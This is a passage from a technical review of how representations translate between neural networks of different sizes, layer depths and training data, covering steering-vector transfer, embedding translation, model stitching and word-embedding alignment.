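Bello and colleagues did not establish how much two models can differ in size before such transfers fail. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested a much larger difference and included the random-direction controls that the multiple-choice comparison lacked. His direction shortens the written reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, by making the model less likely to stop and recheck its work. To build the direction, he trained a pair of models to describe an activation in words and then rebuild the activation from the description. At 35 points in one solution where Qwen3-1.7B was about to express doubt,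 he edited the description, writing that the model would continue instead. The direction is the average change these edits made to the rebuilt activation.

Vitenko then fitted affine maps from Qwen3-1.7B to three larger models of the same family, using about 46,700 positions in shared text for each. On 400 mathematics questions, the mapped direction shortened the generated text by 31.9% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 30.2% in the 30-billion one and 35.1% in the 235-billion one, compared with 30.2% in Qwen3-1.7B itself. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in each of the larger models. The largest model has about 138 times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B, though it uses only 22 billion of them for any one token.

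These savings are similar partly because Vitenko chose each model's steering strength to match the original's saving on practice questions as closely as possible. The controls are better evidence. Random directions sent through the same maps made the larger models write 3.5% to 7.2% more. Vitenko also built a second direction by the ordinary method of subtracting averages. On the 8-billion-parameter model, this direction saved 22.0% when he mapped it from the small model and 26.7% when he built it in the larger one. Transfer therefore kept about four fifths of the effect in the only case that allows a direct comparison.

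Steering requires little from a translator. It uses a single direction, which fits in any slice, so the rank limit doesn't matter. It also leaves the rest of the large model's activation intact, whereas a stitch replaces all of it. The results still vary with the direction. Chen and colleagues found that steering vectors for common languages transferred between the two Gemma models much better than those for rarer ones.

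Whole activations came through less well in Vitenko's experiments too. He sent the larger models' activations down to Qwen3-1.7B's space, through the description in words, and back up. The rebuilt activations kept 0.334 of the variance for the 8-billion model and 0.386 for the 30-billion one, compared with 0.632 when the small model's descriptions rebuilt its own activations. (Vitenko scaled every activation to length 1 first, so these scores ignore errors in length.) The table separates the stages:

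| Route to the larger model's activation | 8 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Down, into words, and back up | 0.334 | 0.386 |
| Down and back up, without words | 0.584 | 0.686 |
| Up from the small model's own activation, affine map | 0.437 | 0.500 |
| Up from the small model's own activation, nonlinear map | 0.465 | 0.512 |

Vitenko attributes most of the loss to the step through words, since the maps alone lost much less. The two upward routes start from the small model's own activation, so they test translation itself. They explained only about half of the variance, less than the round trip did, as with Gemma. Adding a nonlinear network with 4,096 hidden units raised the score by less than 0.03, so the limits of an affine map don't seem to be the main obstacle.

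Width can't be the main obstacle in the 30-billion model either. Its residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, the same as Qwen3-1.7B's, so a linear map between them can have full rank. An affine map still missed half of the variance. Some of that half may be information that only the larger model computes. Vitenko found a sign of this when he compared moments at which the two models had read the same text but differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. Descriptions of their activations reflected this difference only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.19, and were mostly about the shared text.

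### Embedding models of unequal size

Retrieval is also easier than reproducing a whole activation, because a translated vector only has to be closer to its own target than to the others. Jha and colleagues used vec2vec to translate between gte, which has 109 million parameters and 768 dimensions, and a Qwen embedding model with 4 billion parameters and 2,560 dimensions. Among 1,024 candidates, top-1 accuracy was 0.92 from gte to Qwen and 0.88 in the other direction, compared with 0.001 for guessing.

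The upward translations had an average cosine of only 0.50 with their targets, which corresponds to an angle of about 60 degrees. Retrieval still picked the right target more than nine times in ten. A 768-dimensional slice leaves out most of Qwen's space but has ample room to keep a thousand passages apart, so successful retrieval doesn't show that the small model represents everything the large one does. The gallery was also an eighth of the size that Jha and colleagues used elsewhere, which makes these scores look better. A difference of 0.04 on a single pair of models is too small to show that translating up is easier.

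### CLIP, where the narrower space is the easier sender

CLIP is a case in which the directions differ in the opposite way from what width would suggest. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. Its vectors have 512 dimensions, and those of the five ordinary text encoders in the vec2vec experiments have 768. Jha and colleagues used Wikipedia passages and only CLIP's text encoder, with 8,192 candidates:

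| Text encoder | Into CLIP: top-1 | Into CLIP: mean rank | Out of CLIP: top-1 | Out of CLIP: mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| granite | 0.35 | 227 | 0.72 | 4.5 |
| stella | 0.31 | 287 | 0.61 | 22.5 |
| gtr | 0.13 | 711 | 0.27 | 155 |
| e5 | 0.01 | 2,568 | 0.01 | 1,692 |
| gte | 0.00 | 3,233 | 0.00 | 2,679 |

Translating out of the narrower space gave a better mean rank than translating into it for all five encoders, and was about twice as accurate with granite, stella and gtr.

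The near-zero scores for gte look like training failures. Vec2vec translates almost perfectly from gte to stella, so translating from gte to stella and then to CLIP should work about as well as translating from stella to CLIP, unless small errors in the first step disrupt the second. An unlucky run explains the difference between directions less convincingly, because each run trains both translators together.

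Even the weak translations into CLIP kept some usable content. Jha and colleagues trained a translator on text alone, used it to move granite's embeddings of photograph captions into CLIP's space, and searched 5,000 photographs with the results. The right photograph was among the top 16 for 23% of captions, compared with 75% for CLIP's own caption vectors and 0.3% for guessing.

Jha and colleagues didn't test why the two directions differ, so any explanation is conjecture. CLIP's short text window seems unlikely to be the cause. Its encoder reads at most 77 tokens, while the others read 512, but the training passages were only 64 tokens long. CLIP probably read most of them whole, although its tokenizer may split some into more pieces. Truncation would also make translation out of CLIP harder than translation into it, the opposite of the observed difference, because the translator would have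 to reconstruct the missing text instead of discarding it.

Crowding in the target space is a more promising explanation, but it can't be the whole one. If CLIP's vectors for different passages lie close together, a small error can bring a translated vector nearer to the wrong one. The optimal-transport baseline gives a rough measure of crowding, because it matched passages no better than chance and returned averages of many target vectors. Its cosine with the correct target was mostly about 0.76 in CLIP's space, compared with 0.69 in granite's and 0.67 in stella's when CLIP was the sender. This fits the results for those two encoders. But gte's space looks even more crowded, at 0.85, and vec2vec translated into it from the other text encoders with a top-1 accuracy of at least 0.93. The space of gtr was the least crowded, at 0.49, yet translation into it from CLIP reached only 0.27.

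CLIP's training objective could explain why crowding hurts translation more for CLIP. Matching captions to pictures does little to train an encoder to separate two encyclopaedia passages that differ in a date or a name. If CLIP gave such passages identical vectors, translation would suffer in both directions, but if it gave them slightly different vectors, only translation into CLIP would suffer much. Suppose two passages are 0.02 apart in CLIP's space and 0.5 apart in granite's. A translator out of CLIP can stretch the difference 25-fold without amplifying random error, because CLIP's vectors contain none. A translator into CLIP has to land within 0.01 of its target, measured along the line between the two passages, to pick the right one.

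To test this idea, one could rescale CLIP's space so that every direction varies equally, train a translator to match the rescaled targets, and then search for nearest neighbours in that space. If tiny differences are the problem, this should close much of the gap between 0.35 and 0.72.

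## Mismatched layers

Models of different sizes usually have different numbers of layers, so anyone translating between them must first decide which layers to join. A poor choice can make two compatible networks look incompatible. In image networks, early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later ones to complex features such as eyes. Guijt, Alderliesten and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stitching for Neuroevolution* that a layer that receives the wrong kind of features will probably produce unusable output.

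The earlier product example shows what goes wrong in each direction. Suppose again that p and q are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the task is to report their product, s. In both networks, the early layers hold p and q separately and the late layers hold only s.

- From early to late, the sender hasn't multiplied p by q yet, and the receiver's remaining layers expect the finished product. An affine translator can't multiply. At best, it gets the sign right for three of the four combinations of p and q.
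- From late to early, the sender has the product but no longer has p and q. The translator can't recover them, but it can output the pair (s, 1). The receiver multiplies the two numbers and gets s, which is always the right answer.

In the second case, the receiver often reaches the right answer from the wrong activations. When p and q are both −1, it receives (1, 1), which normally belongs to a different input. Task-loss matching can find this solution, but direct matching can't, because the product gives no information about p or q separately. The best guess for each is therefore 0, and the receiver multiplies 0 by 0.

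### Late layers feed early ones surprisingly well

*Model Stitching* (2023) used task-loss matching to join 16 small ResNets at every combination of depths. The networks had 10 to 18 layers, and all were above 90% accurate on CIFAR-10. Every block of each network was stitched into every block of all 16, including the network itself, which made 256 ordered pairs of networks. Bansal and colleagues had joined such networks only at equal depths.

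The experimenters expected each sender layer to work well with one or two layers of the receiver at about the same depth. Instead, each worked well with all the layers at the same depth or earlier. If the sender has I layers and the cut comes after layer i, and the receiver has J layers and the cut comes after layer j, accuracy was high, often near 90%, whenever

j/J ≤ i/I.

In a grid of accuracies with one row per sender layer and one column per receiver layer, the successful stitches filled a triangle. The same triangle appeared for stitches between an 18-layer and a 34-layer ResNet in both directions, so relative depth mattered, not the number of layers. Stitches involving untrained networks mostly failed.

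*Model Stitching* offers two explanations. The first is that networks might either keep far more detail than people assume or discard everything except the class, in which case the stitch only has to pass on the class. The second is that the stitch might give the receiver activations that differ from the usual ones but lead to the same answer, as (s, 1) does in the example. The paper calls this the hacking hypothesis and leans towards it, but its tests didn't settle the matter. The hypothesis predicted that the stitches' outputs would be many orders of magnitude further from the receiver's normal activations than those of a directly matched stitch. They were usually further away, but not by as much or as consistently as predicted. Directly matched stitches produced outputs close to the normal activations but classified badly, even after thirty passes through the data instead of four.

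The two explanations are compatible. In the example, the late sender retains only the class, and it also causes abnormal activations in the receiver. Later work supports a mixture of the two. Balogh and Jelasity detected abnormal activations in many stitches between distant layers, but Athanasiadis and colleagues found the same asymmetry with a method that uses no labels.

Counting layers helps explain the triangle. If two networks have eight blocks each, a stitch from block 6 of one into the layers after block 2 of the other gives a hybrid with twelve blocks. A stitch from block 2 into the layers after block 6 gives a hybrid with only four, and a single simple translator has to replace the four missing blocks. The early-to-late stitches were also at a disadvantage because ResNets shrink the image grid as they go, so these stitches had to shrink it too, which loses information. The late-to-early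 stitches only had to enlarge the grid by copying values.

In an appendix, Csiszárik and colleagues had already made a heatmap for two copies of a 20-layer ResNet, but only for the harder direction. They shrank the early activations by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch. They didn't try the reverse because they thought it questionable to enlarge activations without additional information. Their heatmap therefore omits the half of the grid in which *Model Stitching* found its surprising successes. It may also understate how well stitching can work in the half it covers, because they started these stitches from random weights. In another experiment, they found that such stitches sometimes got stuck, while those that started from the direct-matching solution did consistently well.

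A more powerful translator can make up for some of the missing layers. In *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, Traft (2026) joined very low layers of image classifiers to very high ones, and also joined networks of different designs. Traft resized the image grid by interpolation and used nonlinear adapters, some with a bottleneck that reduces the activations to fewer dimensions to save computation. With these changes, the lower layers of ResNet-50 joined to the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, came close to the original networks' accuracy on ImageNet. This shows that the lower layers had kept the information needed for the task, but not that they already represented it in the form the upper layers use, because a nonlinear adapter can do some of the missing computation itself, such as multiplying p by q in the example.

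### How researchers pair layers

The usual rule is equal relative depth. To fill layer l of a target model with L_t layers from a source model with L_s layers, one takes source layer

⌊ (L_s / L_t) · l ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 16 source layers and 28 target layers, target layers 14 and 15 both get source layer 8. Another rule counts backwards from the output, pairing last layer with last layer, and works only if the source has at least as many layers as the target.

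Even when two networks have the same number of layers, they can be harder to stitch together at some depths than at others. Mai and colleagues stitched DINOv2 and SigLIP2, which both have 24 layers, at six matching depths. The table gives accuracy (%) on satellite images for stitches trained only on the task and for stitches first trained to reproduce the receiver's final activations.

| Cut after layer | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
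|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, task only | 25.1 | 39.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, final activations first | 51.7 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, task only | 38.7 | 50.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, final activations first | 53.8 | 53.8 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 |

Better training added 26.6 points at layer 2 in the first direction but only 3.2 at layer 22. Early cuts still scored about 20 points lower than late ones. Mai and colleagues suggest that early layers hold features specific to each model's training, while deep layers hold more transferable ones. But when they inserted the same kind of stitch within one model, it scored lower at every depth than the stitch between models. A mismatch between the models therefore can't explain why early cuts do worse. More likely, a stitch after layer 22 can adapt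 nearly finished features to the new task, whereas a stitch after layer 2 can adjust only simple ones.

Relative depth is also a poor guide when two networks have different designs, because a layer's position no longer indicates its role. Guijt and colleagues instead match layers by how each network is wired, without using the activations. Their algorithm searches for the largest set of pairs whose outputs have compatible shapes, and it forbids pairs that cross. They want to train stitches in both directions at once, and crossed pairs would let activations travel in a loop, from late in network A to early in B and from late in B back to early in A. Because their construction requires this fixed order, it isn't evidence that both networks compute features in the same order. In *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data*, a later study of medical image networks, Guijt, Thierens and colleagues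 (2025) also considered approximate position and matched only layers that handle the image at the same scale. Almost every layer then had a single partner, but the networks already had nearly the same design.

One can also search for the best pairs by measuring similarity, as Chen and colleagues did with SVCCA. Two networks with 12 and 24 blocks offer 288 pairs in each direction, too many to train a stitch for each when the networks are large. Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, avoid this by training a linear classifier on the activations of every block. They then compare the class probabilities that two blocks' classifiers assign to the same images, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

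D(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) log( P(c) / Q(c) ), summed over the classes c.

The divergence is 0 when the two classifiers agree exactly. It is 0.31 if one gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

Sanyal and colleagues tried this on Swin transformers. They had found that stitching the smallest model directly to the largest worked better than going through the middle one, by up to 0.9 percentage points at the same computing cost. They then checked how many of the block pairs in that successful set each method would have chosen:

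| Method | Pairs recovered |
|---|---|
| CKA | 5.5% |
| Cross-entropy | 22.2% |
| Mean squared error | 27.8% |
| Direct matching | 33.3% |
| Existing position rules | 61.1% |
| KL divergence | 88.9% |

All the percentages are multiples of one eighteenth, so the set probably had 18 pairs, of which CKA found 1 and the KL divergence found 16. Sanyal and colleagues built the set by pairing blocks according to position, so the test measures how well each method reproduces one good set of pairs. Other pairs might have worked just as well.

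With the same amount of compute, their method improved accuracy on ImageNet by at most 1.21 points over the position rules, a modest practical gain. This may understate how much pairing matters, because they trained the stitched networks further before scoring them, and training can repair a poor pairing. The KL divergence also compares only how far two blocks have progressed in sorting the images into classes. Two blocks can be equally far along while using quite different features, like the colour and digit networks of Smith and colleagues.

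### When no single layer matches

When two networks have different depths, a layer in one may have no exact partner in the other. Suppose that a deep network starts with a vector a, adds f in one layer and adds g in the next, while a shallower network goes from a to a + f + g in a single layer. Suppose also that the networks share the same coordinates, and that f and g have length 1 and are at right angles. The deep network's middle state, a + f, then has no counterpart in the shallow one. Using the shallow network's state before or after its layer to predict a + f gives a squared error of 1, while using the average of the two states, a + f/2 + g/2, gives an error of 0.5.

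Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, built a translator that learns such mixtures. Their method, MATCHA, takes the activations of every source layer on the last token of a prompt and predicts those of every target layer. Let X be the table of source activations, with one row per layer. MATCHA has three steps:

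1. Multiply X by a learned matrix W_K, which gives every source layer a short vector, its key. Every target layer has a learned vector of the same length d, its query. The queries, collected in a table Q, stay the same for all prompts, while the keys change with the prompt.
2. Compute the layer map M = softmax( Q(XW_K)ᵀ / √d ). The softmax turns the scores for each target layer into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three source layers, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
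3. Mix the source layers with these weights and convert the result to the target's coordinates, Z = (MX)W. A small nonlinear network then adds a correction to Z. The matrix W and the correction network are the same for all layers.

Training adjusts all the parts together to minimise the squared error of the predictions. Sudakov and colleagues tested the method on all 42 ordered pairs of seven language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used 1,030 conversations for training and validation and 300 prompts for testing. The table gives top-1 accuracy:

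| Layer pairing | Similar size | Larger → smaller | Smaller → larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth, separate linear maps | 0.541 | 0.617 | 0.627 |
| Weighted by CKA | 0.544 | 0.634 | 0.567 |
| Backwards from the output | 0.716 | 0.759 | – |
| Relative depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| MATCHA | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |

The last four rows use the same kind of shared conversion between coordinates, so they differ only in the layer map. The first row uses the same pairs of layers as the fourth but fits a separate regression for each pair, and it does much worse, which shows how much the conversion itself matters. These regressions probably overfitted, because all seven models have more dimensions than there were training conversations. The CKA row may understate how well CKA works. A softmax over scores between 0 and 1 is nearly flat, so unless Sudakov and colleagues sharpened the scores,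 a layer with a CKA of 0.9 got only 1.5 times the weight of one with 0.5.

MATCHA's layer maps mostly matched early layers with early layers and late layers with late ones, and each target layer drew on several neighbouring source layers. When the models had different numbers of layers, the matched layers were often at different relative depths. Maps involving Gemma were less clear, and translation to and from Gemma was worse. The largest gains over matching layers by relative depth came between models from different families.

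Sudakov and colleagues conclude that the correspondence between layers is inherently many-to-many, but one of their own comparisons casts doubt on this. They trained two versions of MATCHA that used the same mixture of layers for every prompt. They then measured the overlap between an item's five nearest neighbours in the two models being translated (shared neighbours divided by all the neighbours on either list). The fixed versions scored 0.37 and 0.34, compared with 0.42 for MATCHA and between 0.38 and 0.40 for matching single layers by relative depth. Fixed mixtures therefore did no better than single layers, and MATCHA's advantage seems to come from adjusting the mixture to each prompt. That might mean that the correspondence varies with the prompt, or only that a more flexible translator fits better. Performance fell sharply when they cut each mixture down to its most important layer,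 but they apparently did this to maps already trained to use several layers.

Better pairing also helped much less by other measures. One was the overlap between the five most likely next tokens under the translated activations and the five under the target model's own activations. MATCHA's overlap scores were between 0.42 and 0.46, at most 0.014 higher than those of the best fixed pairing. Two lists of five that share three tokens would score 0.43.

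As a practical test, they trained probes on one model to detect when it was about to answer a trivia question wrongly, then applied the probes to translated activations from another model. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. MATCHA improved on the best fixed pairing from 0.647 to 0.683 for models of similar size and from 0.664 to 0.693 from smaller to larger, but made no clear difference from larger to smaller (0.654 and 0.658). An optimal-transport method that retrieved the right prompt at most 4% of the time still scored between 0.64 and 0.65, so this task requires little of the accuracy that retrieval measures.

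MATCHA made 36% to 39% fewer retrieval errors than the best fixed pairing in each group of models. The remaining errors affect 15% to 19% of prompts. A poor choice of layers can't explain all of them, because MATCHA could use every layer of the source model. The conversion between coordinates could account for many of them, since the translator was trained on so few conversations. Fitting the same translator on far more text would show how many.

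## Different training data

Unfamiliar data can disrupt a translation in two ways. The two models may have learned from different data, so that one lacks something the other has. Or the models may be compatible, but someone fitted the translator on one kind of input, such as encyclopaedia passages, and used it on another, such as medical records. Both problems produce the same poor score, but more varied training examples for the translator reliably fix only the second.

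### From ImageNet to faces

Bansal and colleagues stitched together networks trained on different samples of the same kind of data with little loss in performance. Lenc and Vedaldi had more trouble with a network trained on photographs of places, especially when they stitched at deep layers.

Csiszárik and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2021 with Inception V1, another image classifier. Their sender had learned from ImageNet. Their receiver had learned from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, to answer 40 yes-or-no questions about each face. As a control, they also stitched together two face networks that differed only in their random seed. The table gives accuracy relative to the receiver's own (%), with the cuts running from early to late:

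| Stitch | Layer 3a | Layer 4a | Layer 4d | Layer 5b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → faces, task-loss matching | 99.77 | 99.41 | 98.42 | 97.02 |
| ImageNet → faces, direct matching | 97.72 | 97.73 | 93.45 | 95.57 |
| Faces → faces, task-loss matching | 99.88 | 99.85 | 99.91 | 100.08 |
| Faces → faces, direct matching | 99.45 | 99.41 | 98.80 | 99.92 |

A 3% loss is larger than it sounds, because always giving the more common answer to each question, without looking at the face, already reaches 87.63% on this scale. That is only 12.37 points below the receiver's own accuracy. As a share of those 12.37 points, task-loss matching loses 2% at layer 3a and 24% at layer 5b, and direct matching loses 53% at layer 4d.

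The control rules out stitching itself as the cause of these losses. After layer 5b, the receiver has only an averaging step and one linear layer left, so the hybrid stitched there amounts to a linear classifier of the ImageNet network's features. Its shortfall supports the view that the models hold different content, since recognising animals and vehicles requires little detail about faces. The ImageNet network may still encode some of that detail in a form that a linear map can't use.

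### Word embeddings and the shape of a language

Researchers studying translation between languages had already found a much more severe failure. A word embedding is a vector that an algorithm learns for a single word from the words near it in a large body of text. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017) introduced MUSE, an unpaired method that trains a linear map adversarially, much as vec2vec later trained nonlinear networks. MUSE then collects pairs of frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours after translation and refits a rotation to these pairs.

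Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested MUSE on languages and texts that its developers hadn't tried. The method assumes that the two sets of vectors have roughly the same shape, so they needed a way to measure how far this is from being true. Their measure has three steps:

1. Take ten words and their translations. In each language, draw a graph that links every word to its nearest neighbour.
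2. Write each graph as a matrix L = D − A. A has a 1 for every pair of linked words and 0 elsewhere, and D has each word's number of links on its diagonal. This matrix is the graph's Laplacian.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of both matrices, sort them from largest to smallest, and add up the squared differences: Δ = Σ (λᵢ − μᵢ)². The sum stops as soon as the eigenvalues included make up 90% of the total for one of the graphs.

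The eigenvalues depend only on the pattern of links, so they can be compared without knowing which words correspond. Suppose one language links cat, dog, wolf and fox in a chain, while the other links dog to each of the other three. The chain has eigenvalues 3.414, 2, 0.586 and 0, and the star has 4, 1, 1 and 0. The first two make up 90% of the chain's total, so only those are compared, giving Δ = 0.586² + 1² = 1.34. Identical graphs give 0, but so do a few different ones. Choosing corresponding words for the graphs takes a dictionary, so the measure can be used to explain a failure but not to predict one when there are no matched words.

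Søgaard and colleagues averaged over ten such samples for each pair of languages and compared the result with top-1 accuracy on 1,500 test words. The last column shows a rotation fitted to words with the same spelling in both languages, many of them names:

| Languages | Δ | Unpaired (%) | Identical spellings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 2.07 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| English–Polish | 2.56 | 46.8 | 52.6 |
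| English–Turkish | 3.14 | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| English–Hungarian | 3.27 | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 3.98 | 29.6 | 24.4 |
| English–Greek | 5.01 | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| English–Estonian | 6.61 | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| English–Finnish | 7.33 | 0.1 | 28.0 |

Unpaired translation did worse when the shapes were less alike, with a correlation of magnitude 0.89. But the zeros at the bottom are mostly due to the translation method. Using a few identically spelled words raised accuracy to between 28% and 43%, and about one in ten runs with a different random seed did as well on these languages as on Turkish. Shortening the vectors from 300 to 40 dimensions also raised the three scores, to between 14% and 24%, though it lowered the Spanish score to 50%. More text didn't help, as accuracy was still zero with 1.7 billion words of Finnish.

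The rest of the decline seems more likely to reflect a real difference between the spaces. Across the same eight pairs, Δ also correlates with the last column at about −0.69, so differences in shape seem to lower accuracy even when the translator starts from known matches. But eight pairs is a small sample, and the number and quality of identically spelled words vary between languages.

The subject of the text mattered as much as the language. Søgaard and colleagues trained embeddings on parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents, using 1.1 million sentences from each. Unpaired translation from English to Spanish worked when the embeddings for both languages were trained on the same source, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero when the sources differed. A rotation fitted using identically spelled words still did reasonably well in many of these cases, which again suggests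 that the problem was in the search for the map.

They also got zero when they used different learning algorithms for English and Spanish. Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018), in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, removed the language difference by translating English into English. MUSE matched more than 99% of words when the same algorithm learned from two separate samples of Wikipedia, but none for any of the ten pairs of different algorithms. A rotation fitted to 5,000 known words matched between 96.7% and 99.9% for the same ten pairs, which shows that an almost perfect map existed each time but MUSE couldn't find it.

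This conflicts with *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, which reports that MUSE can align English embeddings from different algorithms if they were trained on the same text. Adversarial training results vary a lot between runs, so both findings may be correct. The 2017 paper does report more difficulty aligning embeddings trained on Wikipedia with those trained on Gigaword, a news archive, mainly for rarer words. These words appear in few contexts, so changing the source text can considerably change their neighbours in the embedding space.

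### Changing the data and keeping the architecture

In these experiments, the language, subject and quality of the text often changed together. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks with the same architecture and amount of data, and changed only the fraction of training examples that the two shared, from none to all. The networks included image classifiers and language models. CKA rose steadily with the overlap in nearly every case, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of input.

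They then kept the images the same and changed the labels. Each image had a shape, a digit and a colour. In the least similar pair, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit, while both networks in the most similar pair learned to name all three attributes. CKA rose as the labels overlapped more, so two networks can differ considerably even when they have seen the same images. Smith and colleagues' colour and digit networks are a more extreme example.

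Li and colleagues calculated the mutual information between CKA and the amount of overlap, which was 0.36 for shared examples, 0.57 for shared labels and 0.75 when both increased together. These figures don't establish that labels matter more, because they come from different datasets and because mutual information measures how reliably CKA indicates the amount of overlap. A small but very regular rise in CKA can therefore score higher than a large, noisy one. This was also a mild test of different training data, since even the networks with no shared examples had learned from the same kind of data.

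The contrast is stronger among scientific models. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, mostly using a version of CKA that considers only near neighbours. On materials like those in the training data, the models grouped by training dataset. For example, models with the eSEN design trained on the OMat24 dataset were more similar to models of another design trained on OMat24 than to eSEN models trained on a different dataset. However, these were existing models whose datasets differed in size as well as content.

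On large molecules unlike anything in most of the models' training data, the models grouped by architecture instead. Almost all of them predicted energies poorly, yet their representations contained nearly the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had all lost the same important details. A translator between two such models could score highly because there is so little information left to translate, which supports the sceptical view of high scores.

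For ordinary photographs, architecture may generally matter more than training data. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) compared well-known vision models on CIFAR-10 images, which it treats as unfamiliar to the models. Transformers formed one group and convolutional networks another, even though some of the transformers were trained on images alone and others on images with text. None of these three studies fitted translators, so they show which models have similar geometry but not how much a good translator could recover.

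### A translator far from its training text

The second kind of mismatch is between the text a translator was trained on and the text it is given. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on passages from Natural Questions and then tested it, without retraining, on 800 tweets and 8,192 patient records. Over the fourteen pairs of encoders whose raw vectors don't already match, top-1 accuracy averages 0.95 on Natural Questions passages, 0.92 on tweets and 0.21 on patient records. They describe the translators as robust even to inputs very unlike the training data, which is largely right for the tweets but not for the patient records.

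Each cell in the table gives the mean cosine with the correct target, followed by top-1 accuracy:

| Pair | Natural Questions | Tweets | Records | Records, untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| granite → gte | 0.87 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
| gtr → e5 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.53 | 0.82 / 0.01 | 0.09 / 0.00 |
| granite → gtr | 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.74 / 0.99 | 0.74 / 0.60 | −0.02 / 0.00 |
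| e5 → gte | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.99 | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.69 / 0.98 |
| gte → stella | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.56 / 1.00 |

The tweets' smaller candidate pool, 800 compared with 8,192 for the records, explains little of the difference. From granite to gte, the correct record ranked 346th on average. Keeping a random 800 of the records would remove about nine-tenths of the wrong ones ranked ahead of it, which would bring its average rank to about 35, compared with 1.26 for the correct tweet. Gte and stella share a backbone and their vectors match without translation, so the perfect score from gte to stella isn't evidence of robustness.

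### Why the cosine hardly moves

When translating from granite to gte, accuracy on the records is less than a tenth of what it is on tweets, although the cosine is 0.85 on both. From gtr to e5, the cosine is slightly higher on the records than on the tweets. Cosines alone therefore don't show that the translators work less well on the records.

The cause is crowding, as with gte's vectors for ordinary passages. Patient records resemble one another, so their vectors lie close together. Suppose all the target vectors have length 1, and let r be the length of their average. A vector pointing in the direction of that average has a mean cosine of exactly r with the targets, and two targets picked at random have a mean cosine of about r². A guess made with no information about which record is right can't score higher than r on average.

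The optimal-transport baseline gives an estimate of r. On the records, it reached a cosine of 0.92 in gte's space and 0.93 in e5's, although it ranked the correct record little better than chance. So r must be roughly 0.92 or more in gte's space, and two unrelated records there have a cosine of at least about 0.85, which is also the cosine between granite's translated vectors and their correct targets. In e5's space, two unrelated records have a cosine of about 0.86, higher than the 0.82 between gtr's translated vectors and their targets.

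The translations still contain some information about the individual record, since the correct record ranked on average in the top 5% for granite to gte and the top 18% for gtr to e5. They land in the region where medical records lie, but too far from the correct record to identify it. Subtracting the average target vector before computing cosines would show this, because a translation that captured only what all the records share would then score about 0.

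### Whether the encoders or the translator failed on the records

Between e5 and gte, the translator clearly caused the loss of accuracy. Without translation, e5's vectors matched the right record 98% of the time. Translation lowered this to 60%, even though it raised the cosine from 0.69 to 0.87. It also lowered accuracy and raised the cosine in the other three cases pairing e5 with gte or stella. The encoders already distinguished the records in compatible ways, and vec2vec moved the vectors towards the right region but blurred the differences between them.

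For encoders with different backbones, the evidence is less direct. Translating from gte to gtr scored 0.12 on the records, but translating from stella to gtr scored 0.56, and gte's records match stella's perfectly. As with translation into CLIP, going through stella would probably work better than translating directly, so much of the failure from gte to gtr probably comes from the translator too. Jha and colleagues could have settled this for every pair by fitting a rotation on some matched records and testing it on others, but they didn't try this.

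There is a simple reason why a translator might fail on new subjects even when a good map exists. Suppose that one coordinate of the sender distinguishes between drugs, and that its standard deviation is 0.01 across encyclopaedia passages but 1 across patient records. With 10,000 training passages and random errors of about 0.1 in the target, regression gets the weight for this coordinate wrong by about

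0.1 / (0.01 × √10,000) = 0.1.

This shifts a translated passage by only about 0.001, so tests on more passages wouldn't reveal the problem. But it shifts a translated record by about 0.1, which may be enough to confuse it with another record. A nonlinear translator such as vec2vec can go wrong in even more ways outside the region where it was trained.

A change of subject doesn't always do this much damage. Mai and colleagues' stitches, fitted on general images, lost very little on satellite images. The general images were probably varied enough to constrain most of the directions that mattered, and sorting images into classes takes much less precision than finding one patient's record among thousands.

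## Linear maps from vision models into language models

A vision model and a language model share neither inputs nor training data, so anything their representations have in common must come from photographs and sentences being about the same things. These similarities are enough for a language model to describe pictures when a single matrix maps the vision model's representations into its own, although much of the detail is lost.

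### Captioning through one linear layer

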